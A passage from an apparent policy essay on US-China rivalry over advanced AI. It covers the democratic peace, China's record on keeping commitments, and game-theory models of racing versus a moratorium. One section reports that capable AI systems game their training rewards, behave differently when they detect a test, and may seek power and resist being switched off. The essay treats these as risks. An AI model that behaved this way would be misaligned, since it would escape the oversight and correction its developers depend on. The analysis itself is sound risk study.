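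RAND has also simulated a crisis of this kind. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants faced an imagined national security emergency, "Two Moonshots", which was also meant to be a sign that transformative AI was on its way. Someone playing the national security adviser led them in working out what the situation meant for the United States. Such an exercise can show how Americans might reason in a crisis, but it provides little evidence of what officials in Beijing would do, and participants don't bear the consequences of their choices.

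## Does China's form of government matter?

A government that is falling behind in AI has less reason to attack if it expects the winner to leave it alone, and that expectation may depend on who the winner is. Mearsheimer thinks a democratic China would compete as hard as the present one. Liberals disagree, as do some realists, although these realists care less about elections than about leaders' ambitions and choices.

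### The liberal case

Immanuel Kant wrote in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that citizens who have to fight a war and pay for it will hesitate to start one, while a king can declare war and go on hunting and feasting. The political scientist Michael Doyle revived the argument in 1983, when he pointed out that liberal democracies had fought many wars but almost never against each other. Political scientists call this pattern the democratic peace.

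Liberals add that leaders who settle disputes by compromise at home expect other democracies to do the same, and that outsiders can more easily judge a democracy's intentions. A foreign government can learn a lot about American AI from newspapers, congressional hearings, lawsuits and employees who resign in protest. The US government can learn much less about Chinese AI from such sources. Liberals can therefore accept that states live under anarchy and still argue that some are easier to trust than others.

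### Win first, bargain afterwards

Several influential writers on AI think democracies should get well ahead of China and negotiate from that lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers, who might one day refuse to shoot. Robots would obey every order and AI could check every citizen for disloyalty, so a dictatorship with superintelligence might never end. He wants a world in which people can still discover and correct their mistakes, and he doesn't claim to know that Western values are the right ones.

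He considers an early treaty almost hopeless, because governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see how much they could win by cheating for a few months. He would prefer a lead of about two years, so that the United States could give up part of it to make its systems safe. Once an American victory was clear, Washington would offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence if China accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

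Amodei proposed a similar strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the main passage, in which a coalition of democracies uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offers AI's benefits (the carrot) to countries that help it promote democracy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he named the Communist Party as the most likely source of AI-enabled tyranny and opposed selling it any chips. He was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons. In June he suggested that the coalition could eventually admit less democratic countries that met its standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression.

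By September he wanted more from Beijing, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) calls for democracies to try to coordinate a slowdown with authoritarian governments, as far as possible and with serious attention to checking compliance. He still wanted to keep the restrictions on chips. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused him of fearmongering, and that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

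Supporters of this approach think a lead is compatible with cooperation. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies and so has a commercial interest in the matter, argued in May 2026 that a lead of 12 to 24 months would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), by contrast, rates the potential for cooperation as medium-low on catastrophic risks and negligible on how states use AI to govern, and recommends decisive superiority instead.

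The strategy runs into Fearon's commitment problem. Aschenbrenner hopes that an American promise not to interfere in China will prevent a last-ditch Chinese attack, but this can work only if Beijing believes the promise. Amodei makes it harder to believe by writing that democracies should help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and by raising the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. Democracies can't credibly offer the Communist Party safety while working to end it, and a Chinese leader who read Amodei could reasonably conclude that losing the race meant losing power.

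*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs magazine article, also criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma and thereby encouraging the danger he fears. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI safety, objects in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the strategy goes against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China. Supporters can answer that a permanent tyranny would be so bad that preventing it is worth the risk of some extra hostility. This answer is serious, but it supports seeking a lead only if the leader eventually stops to bargain. Qian found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough.

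If obedient machines can free a dictator from depending on soldiers, they can do the same for an elected president. That would weaken Kant's argument, which relies on citizens who can refuse to fight. Amodei accepts that the danger extends to democracies. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of worries, after the Communist Party, and wants firm limits on what they may do with it at home.

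### Realists who look inside the state

Jonathan Kirshner, a political scientist at Boston College, defends classical realism. This older branch of the theory takes politics and ambition as seriously as anarchy. In *Addressing the China Challenge* (2023), he argues that fear cannot explain most of what great powers do, because most of them are very safe most of the time. China is far more secure than it was 40, 80 or 150 years ago. If it wanted only to survive, its foreign policy could be less active than it used to be. Kirshner thinks it wants status and deference, as rising powers usually do.

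This makes Kirshner more pessimistic than Mearsheimer about China's motives but calmer about policy. He thinks a Chinese war for control of Asia is unlikely, because it would probably ruin China. He worries more that neighbouring governments will see no alternative and gradually defer to Beijing, so he wants the United States to keep enough forces and friends in the region to reassure them, without competing for military supremacy. He also rejects Allison's reading of Thucydides. He argues that Athens and Sparta both chose war knowingly, and that the real trap was the arrogance that later led Athens to invade Sicily.

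Kirshner regrets China's turn towards "personalist authoritarianism", but he expects arrogance from rising powers in general, and from the United States too. This suggests that a large lead in AI could be dangerous to the country that has it, whatever its form of government.

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. How threatening a state looks depends on its total strength, its distance, its ability to attack and how aggressive it seems. This explains why Western Europe and Japan sided with the stronger superpower in the Cold War. In AI, distance matters less and outsiders find it hard to measure a rival's ability to attack, so governments may rely more on their impression of its intentions.

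Stephen Walt does not list regime type among the things that make a state threatening, but it affects how threatening a state seems. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans and Britons whether they would support attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Support was more than ten percentage points lower when Tomz and Weeks described the country as a democracy and kept everything else the same. Americans would probably also be less willing to support sabotaging China's data centres if its government were elected.

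Yan Xuetong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, puts political leadership at the centre. In *Leadership and the Rise of Great Powers* (2019) he expresses a country's power as

(4) power = (military + economic + cultural strength) × political capability

Yan treats a state's power as its resources multiplied by its political capability, and uses this to explain how a rising state can overtake a richer one whose leaders fail to reform it. A country with 100 units of resources and a political capability of 0.6 has a power of 60, slightly less than the 63 of a country with 70 units and a capability of 0.9. The equation makes his position clear, but nobody can measure political capability well enough to test it. He also thinks a leading state needs a reputation for keeping its word, because other states are then more willing to follow it. Since the same political system can produce very different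 leaders, a new general secretary could change China's policy more than a new constitution would.

### Do authoritarian states want more?

The case that China's political system makes it a worse partner combines three claims about authoritarian states: that they want more, hide more and break more promises. The evidence differs for each claim.

The democratic peace is one of the most robust patterns in the study of war. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo found that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain the pattern away. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa had argued in 1995 that the peace appears mainly after 1945, when most democracies were allies against the Soviet Union. Imai and Lo's result makes it hard to dismiss the pattern as an accident, but it cannot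 show how two democratic superpowers would behave as rivals, because there has never been such a pair.

The pattern also concerns pairs of states. Democracies often fight autocracies, and the United States has fought many wars since China last fought one in 1979. M. Taylor Fravel of MIT found in *Strong Borders, Secure Nation* (2008) that China had offered compromises in 17 of its 23 territorial disputes since 1949, often when its rulers faced trouble at home. An insecure dictatorship may sometimes prefer a quiet border to more land. This record is less reassuring than it was in 2008, given China's later conduct in the South China Sea and the deadly fighting on its border with India in 2020.

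Autocracies also differ in how often they start conflicts. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks found that civilian regimes whose leaders answer to a party elite start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, while personal dictators start considerably more. For about thirty years after Mao, China was much closer to a party regime. Xi has since removed the presidential term limit, taken a third term and purged many senior generals, so Weeks's research now gives more reason for concern about China than it did in 2014.

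Even if democratisation made war unlikely, it might not end competition over technology. In the 1980s Japan was a democracy, an American ally and host to American troops. After Japanese companies overtook American ones in memory chips, the United States pressed Japan into a semiconductor agreement in 1986, and a year later it put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese electronics. But the two countries did not start an arms race. Liberals can credit democracy for this, while realists can point out that Japan had no nuclear weapons and relied on the United States for protection.

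### Do they hide more?

The evidence for secrecy is stronger. Luis Martínez, in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night, which governments find hard to fake. He estimated that autocracies exaggerate their annual growth by about 35 per cent, so a reported rate of 5.4 per cent might really be 4 per cent.

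Democracies can keep large secrets too. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and Harry Truman learned what it was for only when he became president. In AI, Chinese companies have often published their models and methods while American companies kept theirs private. But outsiders learn much less from this openness about what the Chinese armed forces and security services are doing. Beijing's secrecy makes good intentions harder to believe, though it doesn't prove bad ones. China would therefore need to accept more inspection than an open country to earn the same trust.

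### Do they break more promises?

Liberals argue that democratic leaders make believable promises because voters can punish them for going back on their word. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Weeks argued that a dictator can face it too if powerful insiders can remove him and foreigners can see that they might. She tested this by looking at how countries responded to military threats. Threats from democracies worked no better than those from most autocracies, but threats from personal dictators, whom few insiders can safely challenge, were less convincing.

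Michaela Mattes and Mariana Rodríguez applied similar reasoning to cooperation in *Autocracies and International Cooperation* (2014). They argued that democracies cooperate well because their leaders are accountable, their policies are hard to change suddenly and their politics is fairly transparent. Single-party regimes have more of these qualities than personal dictatorships do, and the study found that they also cooperate more. Like the research on war, this finding was more reassuring about China before Xi gathered so much power.

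Chinese leaders may also face some pressure from the public. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested this in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), using survey experiments in China about territorial disputes. People disapproved more when their government did nothing after an explicit threat to use force. But they liked vague tough talk even when the government didn't act on it, and they accepted restraint more readily if the government said it would lead to success later. Beijing might therefore be able to persuade the public that slowing down AI is a patient way to get ahead, although that message would be unwelcome in Washington.

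Studies disagree about whether democracies are more reliable allies. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that democracies were less likely to break their alliances, while Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued a year later that changes of government make democracies less dependable. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran after a new president took office, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping it. A Chinese negotiator could fairly ask whether an American promise on AI would outlast the next election.

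### How well China has kept its word

In September 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for its own companies. The security company FireEye reported fewer Chinese intrusions the following year, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the pledge. FireEye attributed the decline to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and to American pressure, which included criminal charges against five Chinese officers. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge. The pledge may have helped for a while, but China seems to have kept it mainly when it had other reasons to.

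China has done better on nuclear proliferation. It helped Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, and it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in 1992. In 1995 a Chinese company sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium. Under American pressure, Beijing promised in 1996 not to assist nuclear facilities that were closed to international inspectors, and in 1997 it agreed to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. It has largely kept both promises, although Chinese companies went on selling missile parts, and the government later supplied Pakistan with reactors, which other exporters thought was against the rules. Evan Medeiros's *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) attributes the improvement to American pressure and to a growing belief in Beijing that proliferation was bad for China as well.

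China's record on trade commitments is mixed. It cut its tariffs substantially after joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001, and it usually changes a specific rule when it loses a case. For example, it ended its export quotas on rare earths after a ruling in 2014. But after it lost a case over foreign payment cards in 2012, no American card company began processing local payments there until 2020. China also promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports in 2020 and 2021. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra amount, though the pandemic made the target harder to reach. The United States has broken trade rules too, and it has disabled the WTO's appeals court by blocking new judges.

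China has been least reliable in keeping promises that limited the Party's control. In a 1984 treaty with Britain, it promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for fifty years after 1997. But in 2020 it imposed a national security law on the city, and it has since jailed much of the opposition.

China has kept its promises most reliably when they were specific, when others could see a violation and when the Party did not have to give up much. An agreement to limit the most advanced AI would probably require the Party to give up a lot and be easy to break in secret. The hacking pledge is therefore a closer precedent than the nuclear promises, and it is discouraging. An agreement to stop AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons should be easier for China to keep, since the Party would gain nothing from breaking it.

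### What engagement with China showed

From the end of the Cold War to 2017, four American presidents encouraged trade with China, partly in the hope that it would become freer and easier to live with as it grew richer. Mearsheimer collects some of their predictions. George H. W. Bush said after the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989 that economic incentives made democracy "inexorable". Bill Clinton said in 2000 that Americans who wanted the Chinese people to have a more open future should support his trade agreement. Based on the link between income and democracy in other countries, the economist Henry Rowen expected in 1996 that China would become democratic around 2015.

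China's income per head grew as expected, from about $300 in 1990 to nearly $9,000 in 2017. South Korea and Taiwan had become democracies as they grew rich, but China became more repressive under Xi and pressed its territorial claims harder.

Mearsheimer sees this as the result of ignoring realism. He thinks that if the United States had restricted trade, China would still have risen, but much later, and would have been too weak to try to dominate Asia. Joseph Nye, a Pentagon official under Clinton, wrote in 2018 that Washington took out an insurance policy in case engagement failed. Mearsheimer answers that engagement weakened any such insurance by making China stronger. In *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019), Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard argues that critics exaggerate how much officials had counted on China becoming democratic. He thinks a main aim of engagement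 was to bring China into international institutions, and that this went fairly well.

Johnston is right that engagement had several aims, but many people predicted that it would make China democratic, and it didn't. That is evidence against the theory that trade makes countries democratic. It tells us very little about whether a democratic China would have been easier to get along with, because China never became democratic. Liberals and structural realists could both have expected trouble from a much stronger China that was still authoritarian.

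The timing does not settle the matter either. China was already becoming more assertive by 2010, after the financial crisis had weakened the West and two years before Xi took over, which fits a theory about power. But Kirshner's and Yan's arguments fit the fact that it went much further under Xi. Both probably mattered, since growth gave China more options and Xi chose more aggressive ones than some of his colleagues might have.

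### What would have to change in Beijing?

Democratisation would probably make war less likely in the long run, but the transition could be dangerous. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in 1995 that democratising countries are unusually prone to war, because politicians competing for mass support under weak institutions often turn to nationalism. Other scholars have questioned how many cases fit this pattern. The worry is plausible for China. Weiss found in *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019) that Chinese attitudes leaned hawkish, especially among the young, and an elected president might be afraid to look weak on Taiwan.

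Holding elections would not be enough for China to win American trust on AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule limiting how many advanced chips most countries could buy, including India and NATO member Poland. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, but the rule shows that American officials did not consider democracy a sufficient reason to share computing power.

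A new leader could change policy faster. Gorbachev began cutting Soviet forces while the Soviet Union was still a one-party state. The structural realists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline had left him little choice. The decline clearly pushed him towards cuts, but an older colleague might have delayed them or used more force in Eastern Europe. China today is in a stronger position than the Soviet Union was then, so a reformer in Beijing would be under less pressure to make concessions.

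New beliefs might be enough without a new leader, but American policy would affect which beliefs took hold. RSIS's *John Mearsheimer in China* (2024) finds that the Chinese government tacitly encourages Mearsheimer's popularity because his account of American containment matches its own. Officials who expect the United States to contain China whatever China does will see little point in restraint on AI, and chip controls make that expectation more plausible.

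Structural realism does not require any of these changes. In 1972, during the Cultural Revolution, Richard Nixon flew to Beijing to meet Mao, whose rule was far more repressive than Xi's. Neither government had become more like the other. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in 1969, and both the US and Chinese governments had come to see the Soviet Union as the greater danger. Their partnership needed little trust, because each would have opposed the Soviet Union anyway. An agreement to hold back on AI would need much more trust, since each government would be giving up something it could use against the other.

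## Does a shared danger from AI change the incentives?

Uncontrolled AI could give the United States and China a common danger, as the Soviet Union once did. If either country built a superintelligence and lost control of it, the harm would probably spread beyond its borders. So even governments that cared only about themselves would have a reason to hold back, whoever ruled in Beijing. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how likely leaders think the danger is and how they weigh it against coming second.

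### How a race could make AI harder to control

Loss of control means people can no longer restrain an AI system that acts in ways they did not intend. Developers train many systems by rewarding good results. They can see what a system does much more easily than why it does it. Rendall and colleagues point out that capable systems often earn the reward in ways their trainers never meant, and that some can tell a test from real use and behave differently in each. A system can be dangerous without being conscious or hostile, because almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off. A system with an aim that nobody chose could therefore come into conflict with people over all of these.

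Nobody knows how likely this is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and found it hard to be very confident either that such AI poses a large risk to human survival or that it poses none. Fearon is more sceptical and asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were once hard to conceive of too.

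A race would leave less time to solve the problem. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it as an assistant, before a more capable one replaces it. A race also makes it harder to stop. Much safety research consists of testing whether a new model is dangerous, and those tests are little help if developers can't stop when they find danger.

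Supporters of racing answer that researchers learn most about controlling powerful AI by working with it. That is probably true, but it is a reason to build such systems at some point, not to hurry from each one to the next.

### Losing, fighting and losing control

Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to superintelligence risks losing the race, provoking a war or losing control of what it builds. Racing harder reduces only the first risk, and at most one country can win.

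They expect a race to make war more likely, partly because it would encourage governments to automate military decisions. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as the dead hand, to launch its missiles after an attack, and a weaker nuclear power that was falling behind might want something similar. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan harder to contain.

Policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it, but they are also unlikely to take much care in building it, which increases the risk of losing control. Campaigners who want a slowdown therefore have to persuade leaders that AI is hard to control as well as powerful.

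Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing at present. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as finding the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Critics of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced in 2025 a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's ambition and falls well short of a national crash programme. But if the Chinese government became convinced that the United States was racing, it might start such a programme, which would make the American story true.

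Under these conditions, it looks fairly easy for rivals to share methods for keeping a superintelligence under control, because no country gains if its rival loses control of one. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Methods for controlling AI are harder to share than these devices, because an AI system that reliably does what its owner wants is also a better weapon. Washington could share a way of detecting deception in AI models without losing much, but it might hesitate to share a method that made Chinese military AI work.

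### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

The danger of losing control of AI does not by itself turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show this, perhaps more clearly than they intended, in four payoff tables. Each table below shows one government's payoffs, and the other government's are symmetric.

| Assumption added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
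|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner's prize is smaller | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation brings gains of its own | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

In the top row, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Adding the dangers of a race cuts the payoff from 2 to 1 when both race, but each government still does better by racing, because 1 is more than 0. The incentive to race depends on whether a government prefers racing alone to having both hold back.

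Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They doubt that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, since a rival might steal its models, sabotage its data centres or be close behind. A government that is sure its rival will hold back now has no reason to race, but if it has any doubt, racing is still the better choice.

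The last step raises the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would also reduce the chance of war and help both countries make AI safer. By the rule for trust in the stag hunt (2), a government should now hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rightly warn against reading much into the exact numbers. If mutual restraint were worth only 3.1, the game would still be a stag hunt, but the government would need to be 91 per cent sure that its rival would hold back.

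The payoff for racing alone deserves more attention. Even a country with no competitor can lose control of its AI, which should lower that payoff further. But such a country can also go slowly and test everything, so the danger may be smallest in the case where racing is most tempting.

Making a race even more dangerous could produce a different game. Suppose that a race between the two governments is so dangerous that it is worth −1 to each, while racing alone is still worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. A government that is certain its rival will race now does better to hold back, which is worth 0, than to race. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Both governments want to avoid disaster, but each gains by convincing the other that it won't stop, so a shared danger can reward the country that seems to care about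 it least.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that racing to build superintelligence is a bad choice even for a government that accepts the usual reasons for racing. Those reasons assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and examine what else would follow from them.

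Under these assumptions, Beijing would have a declining power's motive to attack the American project before it was finished. The United States could avoid an attack only if China did not understand what was at stake, if the project stayed secret, or if China thought it could still win. The first possibility contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and the second is unlikely for a project that needs enormous data centres. The third requires a race so close that the United States has no time to spare for safety. Better security does not solve the problem, because China keeps up if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to use force if they can't.

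The conditions that would give the United States a decisive advantage in AI would also make it more likely to lose control of the technology. If AI improved slowly, China could keep up or catch up, so the United States could get far enough ahead only through very rapid progress. That pace would leave engineers the least time to adapt their methods of control. A system strong enough to defeat any army could also destroy its owner if it escaped.

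Katzke and Futerman also worry that superintelligence would endanger American democracy from within, even if it were perfectly controlled. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but a weaker reason for a government to avoid one, since the people deciding may expect to gain power themselves. It is weaker still in China, where a small group already holds most of the power.

They conclude from these dangers that governments face a stag hunt, which they illustrate with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. Because mutual restraint is worth so much more than the other outcomes, a government would do better to hold back if it thought its rival was more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. Their argument that restraint is better than racing alone is fairly convincing if superintelligence would arrive suddenly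 and the rival could see it coming, but weaker if the leader could build it gradually without provoking an attack.

Nathan Sears, a political scientist, argued that because no state can outlive humanity, a threat to humanity threatens every state's survival. Katzke and Futerman agree, but point out that a state might accept one threat to avoid a likelier one. In their example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as being just as bad as losing control, they will race to build it.

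The result changes if leaders think losing control would be sufficiently worse than Chinese dominance. Suppose Chinese dominance counts as a loss of 1, losing control counts as a loss of 10, and a Chinese project would carry the same 10 per cent danger. Building then has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10, or 1, while holding back has an expected loss of 0.2 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1), or 0.38. Leaders with these beliefs should hold back even if China promises nothing. The same is true if they consider losing control more than about 2¼ times as bad as Chinese dominance.

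Realists have no agreed answer to whether conquest or extinction is worse. By Mearsheimer's definition of survival, a conquered state has failed as completely as an extinct one. Most people would see a difference. Germany and Japan lost their independence in 1945, but their people went on to live long and mostly prosperous lives. When some scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

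### When a moratorium serves both sides

Roussel and colleagues turn this comparison into a mathematical model. Two countries each choose whether to race or pause. A country that wins safely gets 1 point, and one that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1. If the winner's AI escapes control, both countries lose *C* points. The model also includes the size of the leader's head start and the uncertainty of the technology. That uncertainty determines how much the head start is worth.

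In this model, a pause is a slower race with no risk of disaster, since one side still wins. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but if it races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of disaster. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Median estimates for extinction itself are often nearer 5 per cent.

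Suppose the two countries are level, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale). If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A country that races while its rival pauses raises its chance to 82 per cent. In general, when the winner takes everything, racing against a rival that has paused pays only if

(5) *w* × (1 − *r* − *rC*) > *v*

where *w* is the chance of winning by racing alone, *v* is the chance of winning if both pause, and *r* is the chance that a racing winner loses control. With the numbers above, racing pays only while *C* is below about 1.6. If losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good, both countries are better off keeping to a moratorium than breaking it.

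If the rival is already racing, pausing makes sense only once *C* reaches about 8.9. A country that pauses alone cuts its chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but reduces the chance of disaster only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win and may lose control. When *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, the countries are in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did.

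The formulas give quite different thresholds under other conditions:

| Situation | Lowest *C* at which pausing pays if the rival pauses | Lowest *C* at which pausing pays if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Countries level, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Same, but *W* is 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, but uncertainty is doubled | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with a 95 per cent chance of winning if both pause | Any | Any |
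| The country behind that leader | 3.9 | 17.8 |

The last two rows matter most for the United States and China. A leader that expects to win anyway loses almost nothing by being careful. The country behind it has a 5 per cent chance of winning if both pause and an 18 per cent chance if it races, so it may race while the leader waits. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". A large American lead would therefore make a pause easier for Washington to offer and harder for Beijing to accept.

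Washington could make a pause more attractive by promising to share the benefits of superintelligence. If Beijing believed the promise, lowering *W* from 1 to 0.7 would reduce the follower's threshold from 3.9 to about 2.5. Forms of government could also matter, because *W* depends on what each country expects the other to do with a victory. An American who expects permanent tyranny if China wins will put *W* close to 1.

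Racing can look rational again even when the perceived danger is not tiny. If two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all race and one pauses, the other does better by racing when the risk is below about 22 per cent if *C* is 1, about 11 per cent if *C* is 2 and about 5 per cent if *C* is 3. A government that accepted the 5 per cent estimate could therefore choose to race even if it thought losing control would be nearly three times as bad as victory would be good.

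If *C* is 4 or more, racing is never worthwhile in this case, however small the risk. This result depends on the model's assumption that a country gains speed only by accepting danger, so a small risk brings only a small advantage. If racing always raised the chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, a government that put the danger at 1 per cent should race unless it thought disaster about 38 times as bad as victory was good. Someone thinking of human extinction might easily accept that ratio, but a minister who imagines a serious industrial accident would not.

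Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control of AI would harm them, and cite open letters, new safety institutes and opinion polls. In one poll, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity, but the polls are mostly American and so offer little evidence about the Chinese leadership. The US and Chinese governments have both said that people must stay in control of AI, but neither has said how much power it would give up to ensure this.

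### Why rivals might race anyway

Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (2019), applies Mearsheimer's theory to AI. He starts from the hope that AI will serve everyone and from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that countries should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity, but he thinks countries will very likely use AI for war. Under anarchy, nobody can enforce Bostrom's principle, and a country that follows it may find itself at the mercy of one that doesn't. If superintelligence also put global hegemony within reach, an offensive realist would expect great powers to run large risks to get it first.

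One country's caution also benefits countries that take no precautions themselves. If the United States delays a model for a year to make it safer, China gets some of the extra safety and a year to catch up. Each government would therefore prefer the other to wait. Similar problems have slowed cooperation on climate change, where every country gains from lower emissions but would prefer others to make the cuts.

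A country has less incentive to leave caution to others when its precautions mainly protect itself. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments that drop safeguards to win a race make themselves less secure. A country that screens orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes it harder for terrorists to build a biological weapon, and it benefits whether or not its rival does the same. Governments can take such measures without an agreement, but the measures require a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead in superintelligence, so they don't show that a government would be willing to give up that lead.

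Disagreement about the size of the danger may be the greatest obstacle. Two governments can both want to avoid disaster and still act differently because one thinks its methods of control are good enough. Whoever is most optimistic then effectively decides for everyone. If five laboratories each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 41 per cent. Companies that profit from building AI also have a motive to offer reassuring estimates, which leaders who want to win have reason to believe.

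### The atomic bomb and the case against self-help

John Herz, the political scientist who coined the term "security dilemma" in 1950, thought that nuclear weapons had already undermined self-help. In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) he compared states with medieval castles. Castles protected the people inside until gunpowder made their walls useless, and larger states with defended borders replaced them. Bombers and nuclear missiles could pass over any border, so even the strongest state could no longer protect its people on its own. Herz hoped that governments would come to see human survival as a common interest. By 1968 he accepted that states were much more durable than he had expected.

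Daniel Deudney developed a similar argument in *Bounding Power* (2007). He holds that people can live safely under anarchy only while they cannot destroy one another quickly. As weapons improve, the area that needs some common restraint grows, and nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole planet. He wants governments to bind one another rather than form a world state, which might become tyrannical. In a 2024 essay, Deudney and Devanshu Singh extended the worry to superintelligence, which they thought would have powers traditionally attributed to gods.

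Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* that nuclear weapons did not stop the superpowers from competing. They kept large armies in Europe and kept seeking nuclear advantages long after each could destroy the other. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads, and no international authority controlled them. This record is strong evidence against the idea that a shared danger is enough to end rivalry. But the rivalry may still have been unwise, and the superpowers did agree to limit some of their weapons while it continued.

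Herz's argument fits uncontrolled AI better than it fit nuclear weapons. Self-help still works to some extent against a nuclear attack, because a country can deter one. But American threats against Beijing could not restrain an AI system that Beijing had lost control of. American caution would not be enough either, because a Chinese mistake could harm Americans as badly as an American one.

But governments have less evidence of this danger than they had of the danger from nuclear weapons. After Hiroshima, leaders knew what an atomic bomb did to a city. Nobody has yet seen a superintelligence escape control, and a government could sincerely doubt that it would happen while believing that the first country to build one would rule the world.

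## How much lasting power would a lead in AI give?

The belief that the first country to build a superintelligence would rule the world can affect agreements long before a superintelligence exists. If a lead in AI would let one government coerce the other, each has to worry a lot about which one gains more from an agreement. Each can worry less about its rival's share, and accept an agreement that benefits it, if a lead would mostly bring richer companies and better medicines.

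### Grieco's formula for relative gains

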